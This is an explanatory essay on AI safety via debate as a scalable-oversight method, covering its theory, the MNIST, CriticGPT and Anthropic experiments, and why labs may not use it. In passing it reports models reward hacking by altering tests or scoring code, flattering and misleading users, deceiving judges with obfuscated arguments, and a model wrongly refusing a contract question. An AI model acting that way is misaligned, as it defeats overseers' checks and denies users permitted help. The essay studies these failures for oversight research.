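# Was AI Safety via Debate Left Out of Training Because It Was Too Early or Because It Failed?

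## What was debate designed to do?

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot reliably check unaided. Two models argue about the answer to a question in front of a judge, who is either a person or a weaker model, and the winner receives the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers call methods for supervising AI on such work scalable oversight. Eight years later, no leading AI company has said publicly that it trains its released models by debate. The tasks its inventors had in mind may have been slow to arrive, or debate may have worked less well than the alternatives.

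### Training by reward

A language model starts out as a system that continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts a large model at this stage with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Turning such a model into an assistant takes further training, much of it reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, something gives it a score (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The main methods differ in where the score comes from.

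In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs from best to worst. The team trained a second model, the reward model, on those rankings to predict which output a contractor would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward. The contractors preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

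In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model rates replies instead of people. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) sampled two replies to each of a set of harmful requests, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. A model chose the reply that better fitted a written principle, and those choices trained the reward model. About ten principles replaced the tens of thousands of human labels that would otherwise have been needed.

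In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, a program checks the result, so no opinion is needed. For a maths problem with a known answer, the model receives the reward only if its answer matches.

Each of these scores only approximates what the trainers want, and with enough training a model tends to find ways to exploit errors in the score instead of doing the task well, which is called reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that raised their scores on programming tasks by altering the tests or the scoring code, or by finding the stored answer. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) built a programming environment from which the answer could not leak, and nearly every frontier model in the study still looked for it, mostly on the hardest problems. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026),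 in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, list flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that rewards based on opinions wrongly encourage.

Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy or on a scientific experiment. RLVR can't score such a report because there is no answer key. A human rater who doesn't understand the science can only score how good the report looks, and training on that score produces reports that look good. A model rater has the same problem if it is weaker than the model that wrote the report. Debate is meant to provide a usable score in such cases.

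### The game

Irving and colleagues arrive at debate by asking how much help a human supervisor needs. Some tasks a person can simply demonstrate, such as labelling a picture. Others a person cannot do but can recognise when done well; their example is a backflip by a simulated robot with an unnatural body. Then there are answers with flaws too subtle for the person to notice, and for these it would help to train a system that points flaws out. But an alleged flaw may itself be bogus, so somebody has to be able to point out the flaw in the flaw, and so on. Debate is what this sequence leads to if nobody stops it. In its simplest form it goes like this:

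1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The reward is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, such as to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. To save human time, the proposal allows a model to learn to predict the human verdicts and judge most of the debates, much as a reward model does in RLHF.

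The debaters learn by self-play, in which one model plays both sides of the game and so faces a harder opponent as it improves. Self-play had recently produced very strong programs for Go, chess and the video game Dota 2. "AI Safety via Debate" also takes its main analogy from Go. A beginner who cannot tell whether a champion program's opening move is good can still let two copies of the program play the game to its end and count the score.

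The debate exists to produce the reward during training, so users would not see it. Once training is over, the model can stop at step 2 and give its answer without an opponent or judge.

Debate's design depends on what "AI safety via debate" calls its central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a debater who opens with a falsehood will lose to one who exposes it, and training should push both sides to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The paper treats whether the claim holds in a particular setting as an empirical question. The hope is that training will settle into this state, but the paper describes one way it might not: both sides become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to the first lie they meet. Another hope is that models trained by debate end up about as capable as models trained without safety measures. If the central claim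 is false, the same procedure is a good way to train liars. The paper discusses this danger in a section headed "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!", and its answer is essentially to rely on the other debater.

### From a long answer to one checkable claim

The paper's clearest example is counting the prime numbers in a range far too large for anyone to go through. In a small version, the question is how many primes there are up to 1,000. Alice (the debaters are usually called Alice and Bob) says 169. The right answer is 168, but a judge who can't do the count can't tell whether she is right.

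Alice must now split her total between the lower and upper half of the range. She says 95 and 74. The first number is right but the second should be 73, so Bob points to the upper half. Alice then splits the 74 between 501–750 and 751–1,000, Bob points again, and so on. Because her total is wrong, at least one of the two parts must be wrong however she divides it, so Bob can always point to an error. After about ten halvings, the range has shrunk to a single number, and Alice is left claiming that, say, 961 is prime. The judge checks that number, finds that it is 31 times 31, and Alice loses. The judge has only had to do some addition and one test. If Alice had said 168 at the start, Bob would have had no error to point to.

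Arguments in words can narrow in the same way, at least in invented examples. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) describes a debater who claims to be able to reverse the "one-way" function that Bitcoin depends on, and who supports the claim with an impressive but nonsensical argument. The opponent supplies a list of inputs and predicts that the method will fail on at least one of them or take too long. The debater then has to hand over the code. The code doesn't work when it is run, so the judge can reject the claim without understanding the argument for it.

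Most questions are messier. *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) gives the everyday example of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The exchange follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments, leaving out the beaches, the weather and the prices. That path is evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters choose their strongest argument at every turn, so a debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through should lose.

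### The analogy with complexity theory

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes this intuition precise. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in reasonable time, meaning time that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the question. NP contains the problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check, like a completed sudoku. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and, nearly all researchers believe, many problems outside it, such as perfect play in turn-limited Go.

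"AI Safety via Debate" models the human judge as a fast (polynomial-time) program H that reads a statement and returns true or false. Working alone on a question q, the judge computes H(q) and can settle the problems in P. If one model may present a supporting argument x, the answer depends on whether there is an x that makes H(q, x) true, which extends the judge's reach to NP. This corresponds to ordinary reinforcement learning, where a model proposes an answer and a person rates it. With an opponent, the answer depends on whether there is an x that makes H(q, x, y) true for every reply y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and reaches harder problems. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, the game reaches all of PSPACE. In principle, then, a judge that can check only short arguments could settle far harder questions than it could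 alone.

The theorem assumes optimal play, debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical systems to come anywhere near it. They conclude only that the judge's weakness need not be what limits the system. Later theorists found that real debaters can face false arguments too complex for either side to find the flaw, and have designed new rules in response.

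### The 2018 experiment

*AI Safety via Debate* tested the idea on images because language models in 2018 could not hold a debate worth judging. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier trained in advance to guess a digit from a handful of visible pixels. Both debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, six or four in total, which could be misleading but not faked.

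| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Debate, liar may change story | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Half of the pixels came from a debater trying to deceive the judge, yet the judge still did much better than with pixels picked at random. Much of the gain came from requiring the liar to commit to a digit. Without that rule, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, and the advantage of honesty shrank by half or more. Holding a liar to one claim seems to matter a great deal, which fits the prime-counting example, where Alice loses because she cannot take back her total.

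The experiment provides little evidence about training because nobody trained the debaters. A search procedure with full access to the judge picked their pixels, trying 10,000 continuations before each move. The debaters also saw more than the judge, an advantage that is easier to arrange than better reasoning and may have different effects. The researchers played a similar game informally among themselves, using a photograph of a cat or a dog and revealing one pixel per debater. They found it extremely hard to lie successfully but reported no numbers.

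In the announcement that accompanied the paper *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI warned that debating takes more computation than answering directly, so debate might lose out to less safe methods that need less computation. OpenAI also hoped that debate would be useful for weaker systems that people can still supervise, because it might reduce the amount of human feedback they need. Debate was plainly meant mainly for systems too capable for people to judge unaided, but OpenAI also saw a use for it before then.

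### Three things called debate

The literature uses the word for at least three different activities, and results about one of them often turn up as evidence about another.

The 2018 proposal uses debate as a training reward. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a recent example in August 2026. One model plays both Alice, who solves a maths problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. A weaker model reads the exchange and votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25, and both rewards are used to update the model they share.

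Debate can also be used to help a judge, with models that have already finished training. Researchers test whether the judge picks the right answer more often after reading the arguments, and the verdict isn't used to train any model. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran a large study of this kind in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They stated that it gave no direct evidence about debate as a training method, but thought it sensible to check the judging first. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) come a step closer to training in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* by asking whether a verdict reached after a debate would make a better reward label for a stronger model's answer.

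Multi-agent discussion usually has no judge. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own. In one example, the copies had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy first answered 225, changed to 560 after seeing the other's work, and finally accepted the other's correct answer of 595. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems was about 82%, compared with 67% for a single copy and 69% for a plain majority vote. But *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) cites several evaluations in which such discussion does not reliably beat one well-prompted model or a vote among repeated samples. These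 results are disappointing for people who want better answers from existing models, but they are very weak evidence about debate as a source of reward, since the copies have no incentive to expose one another's mistakes and no judge to convince.

Whether debate came too early or failed is a question about debate as a training reward. Studies of judges bear on it indirectly, because a verdict no better than the judge's unaided guess would make a poor reward. But a good verdict isn't enough. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael, whose own experiments had found that debate helps human judges, said that the field had shown how a supervisor can become more accurate, but that the goal was a way to train more accurate models.

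## What do the two explanations claim, and how could evidence tell them apart?

The leading AI companies know about debate. Of the three people who proposed it, Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic and Paul Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, as Patel noted in *Paul Christiano* (2026). The third, Geoffrey Irving, has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. So if these companies train without debate, the reason is probably related to the method itself or to the tasks they had for it.

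The prematurity view is that the tasks debate was invented for had not yet arrived. The failure view is that debate did not work well enough, or worked no better than cheaper methods. The two views lead to opposite advice. If debate came too early, a lab should expect it to become useful as models grow more capable than their supervisors. If it failed, a lab that returns to it will probably waste money again.

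### The case that debate came too early

Rating a model's outputs works as long as the rater can tell good work from bad, and the second debater that Irving and colleagues proposed then adds little. Suppose a lab in 2023 wanted its model to write better emails. A contractor could read two emails and pick the better one in a minute. Adding an opponent, several turns of argument and a judge to read them would have multiplied the cost of each reward and rarely changed the choice. The lab would have been right not to use debate, and its decision would not show how well debate works on harder tasks.

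Some prominent researchers agree that oversight has been fairly easy so far. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic names "the problem of overseeing systems that are smarter than you are" as one of the main reasons to expect trouble, and says that overseeing systems less smart than people "should not be that hard". Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, made the same point in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*: "We're still doing alignment 'on easy mode' since our models aren't really superhuman yet." Neither was discussing debate specifically, but if they are right, the labs had not yet faced the problem that debate is meant to solve.

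Irving gave a more detailed version of the argument in a 2026 interview with Tom Reed for 80,000 Hours. He grants that current models behave tolerably, but points out that companies trained them in settings where they were below human level in many ways. He expects a shift somewhere around human level, when people stop understanding what they are rewarding. He says of what comes after the shift, "None of the data you have is on that distribution."

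Irving and Amodei already disagreed about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew more capable. Irving doubts this, partly because of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022. His team had trained Sparrow mostly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racism. Then they trained it on poetry. It still answered questions without racism, but it would readily write vile racist poems. Reed objected that a much more capable model would surely not make that mistake. Irving accepted that generalisation may improve with capability, but said that Anthropic's Claude Fable had recently treated a question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack.

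If a Go program trains against an opponent of fixed strength, it learns tricks that beat that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. Irving, an amateur player, noticed that he got worse when he played too many weak opponents. A model that trains on the verdicts of a judge who never improves might go wrong in the same way, because the longer it trains, the better it fits the judge's blind spots. In a debate, the opponent improves along with the model, which should matter most when the judge is far behind the model.

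Models are also still poor debaters. According to Irving, their accuracy falls after a couple of turns of arguing with one another, whereas people can debate for hours and cover dozens or hundreds of points. He expects that a superintelligent model would not have this problem, so "we know with high certainty that we're not in the right regime yet". This differs slightly from the claim that current tasks are too easy to need a debate. Someone who thinks debate failed could accept that the debaters are too weak, since a method that breaks down after two turns doesn't work. The two sides would still disagree about whether it will start working later.

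Other methods have succeeded after an early failure or a long wait. Irving recalls that Christiano and Alec Radford tried RLHF on language in the summer of 2017, when he joined OpenAI, and it didn't work. Five years later, RLHF turned GPT-3 into an assistant. Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning took off only with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Irving guesses that it had to wait partly for models that could correct their own errors well enough to keep reasoning without going astray, though he admits he had expected it sooner. These precedents are encouraging, but they include only methods that eventually worked, and the list of training ideas that failed at first and kept failing is presumably much longer.

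Irving is describing how little anyone can learn from present models. He does not offer this as the reason the labs left debate out, so using it to explain what they did requires a further inference.

Irving has responded by helping to found Resolution, a nonprofit that wants to raise $100 million to $150 million initially and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its founding post argues that experiments at AI companies are unlikely to show, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that things will go well. The alternative is to anticipate conditions that nobody can yet observe. Researchers can design small experiments that reproduce an obstacle expected later, for example by making the judge artificially weak. They can also build a mathematical model of a very capable but limited AI and ask whether a method like debate would work on it. So far, Irving told 80,000 Hours, nobody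 can prove even in a toy setting that any of the methods now in use would keep working at scale. So even if debate was left out because it was too early, there is no assurance that it will work later.

### The case that debate failed

Debate's inventors also thought it could be useful for weaker systems, whose work people have been misjudging for years. For example, someone rating a model's summary of a long contract can easily miss a clause the model made up. If the rating becomes more accurate when an opposing model points out that clause, debate should have been useful long before models became superhuman, at least on harder everyday tasks.

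Researchers did look for such gains. Google DeepMind published a large study of judges in 2024 and a training experiment in 2026. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman said debate between AIs with a human judge was his group's main agenda in this area, and credited a collaborator at Anthropic with helping to write it up. On the failure view, so much interest without any known use in a released model means the gains were too small to justify using debate.

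One way debate could disappoint is that training never reaches the honest play that the theory predicts at equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy. Resolution's founding post, which is favorable to debate, calls the method "useless if game-theoretic equilibria are safe but cannot be reached by practical training". The post treats this as a research problem for learning theory and game theory, but a lab that has to ship a model next quarter may reasonably treat it as a reason to use another method.

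In self-play, one model argues both sides, so the critic may miss the same flaws that the first debater missed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) warns that AI outputs may be more correlated than the work of different people, because models share weights, data and training. The paper is about automated research, but the concern also applies to two copies of a model debating each other.

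Another danger is that both debaters learn to manipulate the judge. Irving replies with an analogy to Lyndon Johnson, who could choose when to call a vote as majority leader of the US Senate. Johnson watched senators come and go, and called the vote when enough of his opponents were outside the chamber. Irving says an equally observant rival could have told everybody what Johnson was doing, and the Senate could have changed the rule. The analogy works for tricks that are easy to see once someone points them out, but less well for a long argument whose flaw nobody can find. Liars won with such arguments in OpenAI's experiments with human debaters.

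Irving accepts that these obfuscated arguments have no good solution yet, but says that any method of scalable oversight, including constitutional AI, could run into them if developers push it past the point where people can reliably supervise. This is a fair defence of debate against rival methods, but it doesn't help much against the view that debate failed, because a lab has no reason to choose the most expensive method if they all break down at the same point.

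This view is harder to put names to than the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about controlling advanced AI, is an obvious candidate, and he argued with Irving for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. They began by taking turns naming beliefs they suspected the other would reject, and the listener raised or lowered a hand to show how much he disagreed. In gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky says he expects superalignment, the alignment of superintelligent systems, to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled high disagreement. They spent the rest of the argument on Resolution's plans and then on scalable oversight.

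If Yudkowsky is right about superalignment, neither debate nor anything else that present institutions are likely to do will make a superintelligence safe. But this forecast is about the hardest case, so it doesn't show that debate worked less well than RLHF on ordinary work. A lab could share Yudkowsky's pessimism and still find debate useful for another year or two.

Christiano, who helped to invent debate, is cautious about every method. According to Patel's summary of their conversation, he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Julian Michael comes closer to the failure view when he complains that the field still lacks a way to train more accurate models. But neither is claiming that the labs tried debate and found that it didn't work. Support for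 the failure view comes more from experimental results than from people arguing for it publicly. More researchers may hold this view than have said so in public, because those who drop a method usually move on to the next project without writing a paper about why.

### Two other explanations

Debate may never have had a fair test. A fair test would need a frontier model playing both sides, a judge, tasks hard enough to matter, and roughly as much tuning as RLHF has received. In an online comment, Irving wrote that the oversight experiments of recent years, on debate and other methods, had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. Such experiments would also be unlikely to show that debate can overcome these arguments.

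Cost could explain why nobody ran the proper test. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the algorithms that work for alignment may turn out slower and more expensive than those that don't. He thinks a method that is two to ten times slower might be tolerable during a temporary pause, but that a company in an all-out race will find it hard to adopt. A lab may also expect another approach to work. Bowkis and colleagues name scalable oversight and generalisation from work that people can supervise as two leading candidates for training agents on hard-to-supervise work. A lab that shares Amodei's old confidence in generalisation has little reason to spend heavily on debate.

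The other possibility is that the labs adopted part of debate and dropped the rest. If a model criticises an answer and a grader reads the criticism before scoring, the result is roughly a debate that stops after one reply. Irving believes that since o1 the labs have trained models partly on such self-critique, though he was not at a lab in those years and says he doesn't know for certain. On this account, calling debate absent is a little misleading. The labs would be missing the contest, in which a critic is rewarded for winning and the model that gave the answer can reply.

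What a lab should do depends on which of these is true. If nobody has tried debate properly, somebody should try it now, whether or not superhuman tasks have arrived. If the labs have already adopted the useful part of debate, they can wait and add more turns once a single critique is no longer enough.

### What non-adoption can show

It is tempting to count the absence of debate from released models as evidence that it failed. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why that absence counts for so little. Write P(H) for the probability of an explanation H before the evidence E comes in, and P(E | H) for the chance of seeing that evidence if H is true. The probability afterwards is

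P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(E) is the sum of P(E | H) × P(H) over all the explanations. Here E is the lack of any known adoption by a frontier lab. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of no known adoption if true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate came too early | 35% | 90% | 34% |
| Debate failed | 35% | 95% | 36% |
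| Debate had no fair trial | 15% | 95% | 16% |
| Labs absorbed part of it | 15% | 85% | 14% |

The lack of known adoption barely changes how likely each of the four explanations is, because we would expect it under all of them. Secrecy weakens this evidence further, since a lab that did train on debates might well not disclose it, making "no known adoption" more likely whatever the truth is.

The absence of debate from training would be stronger evidence of failure if labs spent several years training on work that nobody can judge and still did not use debate. If prematurity were the only reason for leaving it out, the chance that labs would still not be using it might fall from 90% to 30%. Someone who began with even odds between prematurity and failure should then put failure at about 76%.

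Experiments can shift the odds faster if the task is hard enough. Suppose a team trains models by debate on work far beyond the judge's ability and compares the result with the best method that needs fewer resources. If debate has a 60% chance of winning if it was merely early and a 15% chance if it is a failure, then starting from even odds, a win raises the probability that it was early to 80%, and a loss lowers it to 32%. On an easy task, debate might have only a 20% chance of winning even if it was merely early. If its chance remains 15% if it is a failure, a loss lowers the probability that it was early only from 50% to 48%.

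This is why Irving can discount disappointing results from current models. It also makes the prematurity view too hard to disprove, because its supporters can call any task too easy after debate has lost on it. They would be more convincing if they said in advance how far behind the debaters the judge must be before debate should win.

### Five predictions

The two views lead to different expectations on at least five points.

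1. How does the benefit change as the judge falls behind? If debate was early, its advantage over a cheaper method should grow with the gap in ability between judge and debaters. If it failed, the advantage should stay near zero, or disappear when the judge can no longer follow the argument. The gap has to be one of skill. A judge who simply hasn't seen the document, as in many experiments, may gain from debate just because the debaters quote from it.

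2. Does the benefit appear only under training pressure? A plain grader can look as good as a debate when it marks the work of a finished model, because that model never learned to fool it. Hundreds of training steps later, the Go example suggests, the model will have found the grader's weak spots. Debate should then pull ahead if the opponent keeps exposing the tricks. A failed method would show no such lead, or the debaters would learn tricks of their own. If a clear lead turned up on today's ordinary tasks, though, it would count against both views and suggest that the labs had never given debate a fair trial.

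3. Do stronger debaters exploit the judge more, or less? If the inventors' central claim about lying and refuting holds, more capable models should gain more as critics than as liars, and false answers should win less often as capability rises. Supporters of the failure view would expect persuasion to improve faster than refutation, with obfuscated arguments as the likely means.

4. Does one critique do as well as a full debate? Today it may, and both sides can explain that, since exchanges between models decay after a couple of turns. The difference lies in the trend. If debate was early, the third and fourth turns should begin to improve verdicts as models get better at keeping track of an argument. If they never do, the labs were right to stop at a critique.

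5. Do the substitutes fail on fuzzy tasks? Irving expects training on self-critique to work for somewhat fuzzy tasks and eventually to break down. The sign would be scores that keep rising while the work, on careful inspection by experts, gets no better or gets worse. If ordinary graders go on working for research plans and policy reports, there is little left for debate to do. But their failure alone would not vindicate it, because obfuscated arguments could defeat debate on the same tasks. Debate would have to do better where the others break down. AI-run alignment research may provide an early test, since Bowkis and colleagues expect some of its output to involve arguments that people cannot evaluate.

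## What did the labs train their models with instead, and did it suffice?

When a lab releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document about the model's abilities and risks. A lab that rewarded its models with debate verdicts could naturally mention it there, but the labs write very little in system cards about rewards of any kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with a flagship model in September, describes the training in a few sentences and doesn't mention debate. OpenAI writes that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to think before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, but it doesn't explain what earns the reward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July, runs to more than 190 pages, but its summary of the training process doesn't mention debate either and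 covers everything after the initial training on text in one sentence. Anthropic writes that it trained the model further so that its behaviour would fit Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the values it wants its models to have.

The closest evidence about Google DeepMind is a research paper in which Kenton and colleagues trained an experimental model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on debate verdicts. They said that, as far as they knew, they were the first to show that such training reduces reward hacking in highly capable models. Google would be unlikely to describe the result that way if it already trained its products on debates, but this is indirect evidence about the Gemini models it sells.

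The omission of debate from these documents is only weak evidence that the labs didn't use it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes some of the new model's better behaviour to "more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning". That could mean better tests, a stronger grader, a critic that points out errors to the grader, or a full debate. Anthropic had another Claude model check a draft of the Opus 5 card for important omissions, and told it that the company did not want to disclose "competitively sensitive information", which very likely includes the design of rewards. Even in a paper about a training method, Kenton and colleagues describe their learning algorithm and maths problems only as proprietary.

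When 80,000 Hours asked Irving how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to keep much more capable models under control, he gave an informed guess from outside the labs. He described character training, which means teaching a model a stable set of values, along with "some version of scalable oversight" and a lot of monitoring. He explained the oversight as models supervising themselves, which could include debate, though he did not name it.

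### Five sources of reward

The methods that labs are known or believed to use differ in what they require of whoever, or whatever, gives the score.

| Source of the reward | What the judge must be able to do | How a model can cheat |
|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | Tell which output is better by reading it | Look right to a hurried reader |
| A model applying written principles | Recognise a breach of the principle unaided | Find wording that the judge overrates |
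| A program | Nothing, but someone must write a test that only good work passes | Pass the test some other way |
| A rubric, or list of criteria | Check each criterion correctly | Mention everything at length |
| The model's own critique | Notice flaws in work as good as its own | Repeat errors it cannot see |

People still supply some of the ratings. Anthropic pays crowd workers to choose between outputs and to look for ways to make its models misbehave. But people are slow and labs need a lot of scores, so labs have a strong incentive to use models as graders.

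Model graders usually need written criteria. According to Irving, Anthropic relies mostly on general virtues and explanations, with about five hard rules, while OpenAI uses many more rules and trains its models to defer more to people. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec and had Astra work through many examples of how its principles apply. Neither company explains how much of the reward comes from a model's judgment of whether an output follows the company's document.

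Kenton and colleagues think AI feedback could become the dominant way to train models on tasks without an answer key, because one general judge can replace many specially built reward functions. They expect labs to use the previous generation of a model to judge the next one, which is convenient but makes the judge weaker than the model it trains. In their maths experiment, a model trained on a weaker judge's verdicts soon won more approval from the judge while its answers got worse.

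A rubric makes the judge's job easier by splitting one hard question into many small ones. OpenAI uses rubrics to evaluate medical answers in a test called HealthBench. It notes that a model can game a rubric by writing longer answers, which have more chances to satisfy a criterion, so it deducts points for length. On the version for clinicians, an answer loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. OpenAI presents HealthBench as an evaluation, so it doesn't show that rubrics supply rewards in training, but a model rewarded by an uncorrected rubric would presumably learn to pad its answers. A debating opponent could point out padding to the judge, but debate has had to compete with simpler fixes such as a length penalty, which does the same job with almost no effort.

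The last row of the table, training on self-critique, is the closest to debate. Irving, judging from outside, suspects the labs have used it since o1 and expects it to break down eventually. He worries because labs have to use each model to help supervise a stronger one. If they instead started with a perfectly good superintelligent model and had it supervise the training of all its weaker predecessors, the result would probably be fine.

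He also says labs can postpone the problem by watching where people's use of their models runs into trouble, then buying or generating training data for those tasks, gradually extending training beyond what a program can check. He thinks this unglamorous process could take them a long way within a few years. If so, a lab might not need a new oversight method until rather later than debate's inventors expected in 2018, which fits the view that debate was left out because it was too early.

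### CriticGPT kept the critic and dropped the contest

In 2024 OpenAI openly tried one part of debate. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 and trained to read a question and an answer and comment on the answer's errors. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked that the file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass the check.

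A critic trained on human ratings will learn to sound perceptive if the raters can't tell which of its criticisms are correct. McAleese and colleagues avoided this by having contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and record what they had done. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew where the bug was, they could easily see which critiques had found it. Their rankings trained a reward model, which was then used to train the critic. To keep the bugs hard to find, the contractors had to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

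On code with planted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On code with errors ChatGPT had made itself, they did so 63% of the time. OpenAI's announcement gives the same 63% for a comparison with ChatGPT's critiques instead of people's, so this figure should be treated with caution. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues estimated that without the special training, a model would need about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to do as well.

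OpenAI ran CriticGPT on a large set of answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic raised a problem, a person checked the answer again, and in 24% of those cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered its rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's usefulness, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to, and a confident objection may sway a rater even when it is wrong. Still, people were evidently approving faulty answers to ordinary requests in 2024. This weakens the strongest version of the view that debate was premature, which holds that raters have no trouble judging answers until models become superhuman.

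OpenAI did not necessarily need debate. CriticGPT kept the critic that shows the judge where to look, but the model that wrote the answer could not reply. The two did not compete for a reward either. The critic's reward came from a model of the contractors' rankings, and the answerer received none. Only the human rater was left to deal with false accusations, and CriticGPT invented bugs much more often than people did. Contractors who worked with its comments invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone and wrote more complete reviews than contractors working unaided. In a debate, the answerer would have had an incentive to expose the invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues thought that a single critique might be "substantially weaker" than a longer exchange.

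The researchers did not test whether better ratings lead to a better model. They considered it too expensive to train one model on ratings made with the critic and another on ratings made without it. They assumed that catching more bugs would help, but noted that it might not, because a critic can remove some human biases and introduce new ones, and a model in training will exploit any bias that is consistent enough. The answers in the study were also short, with errors that a comment could locate in one place.

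OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced that the company was beginning to integrate such critics into its human raters' work. OpenAI's brief description of Astra's training two years later does not indicate whether anything like CriticGPT is still used.

### Anthropic's experiment in 2023

Anthropic went further than OpenAI and trained models on debate verdicts. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used reading-comprehension questions about long stories, each with two possible answers. The debaters, versions of Claude 2, could read the story. The judge, another version of Claude 2, saw only the question, the answers and the arguments. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified or unverified so the judge would know which to trust.

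This was a reduced form of debate. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had ignored their opponent's arguments and lost coherence over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan removed the exchange. Each debater wrote one opening statement without seeing the other's and had to guess what the opponent might argue. A single model wrote both statements. Each side was rewarded according to how much the judge preferred it over the other, so one side's gain was the other's loss. At the same time, Radhakrishnan trained the judge on the correct answers. The models trained on 1,586 questions, and Radhakrishnan kept another 500 for testing.

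| Training steps | Judge who reads the arguments | Judge who sees only the question and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The second judge also trained on the correct answers and didn't improve on the test questions, so the first judge had probably learned something about weighing arguments. But the table can't show how much of the first judge's lead came from having two debaters argue against each other. A judge who has read verified quotations from a story should do better than one who has read none, and Radhakrishnan did not compare the debate with, say, a single model that quoted the most relevant passages.

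The theory gave reason to hope that the judge would become more accurate as both debaters became stronger, but it did not clearly do so. When one debater was much stronger than the other, the judge became much less accurate, and a skilled liar could often beat a weaker honest debater. The trained judge was less affected by this than the untrained one. Radhakrishnan thought the lack of benefit from stronger debaters was probably due to the limited abilities of models at the time and was not strong evidence against debate.

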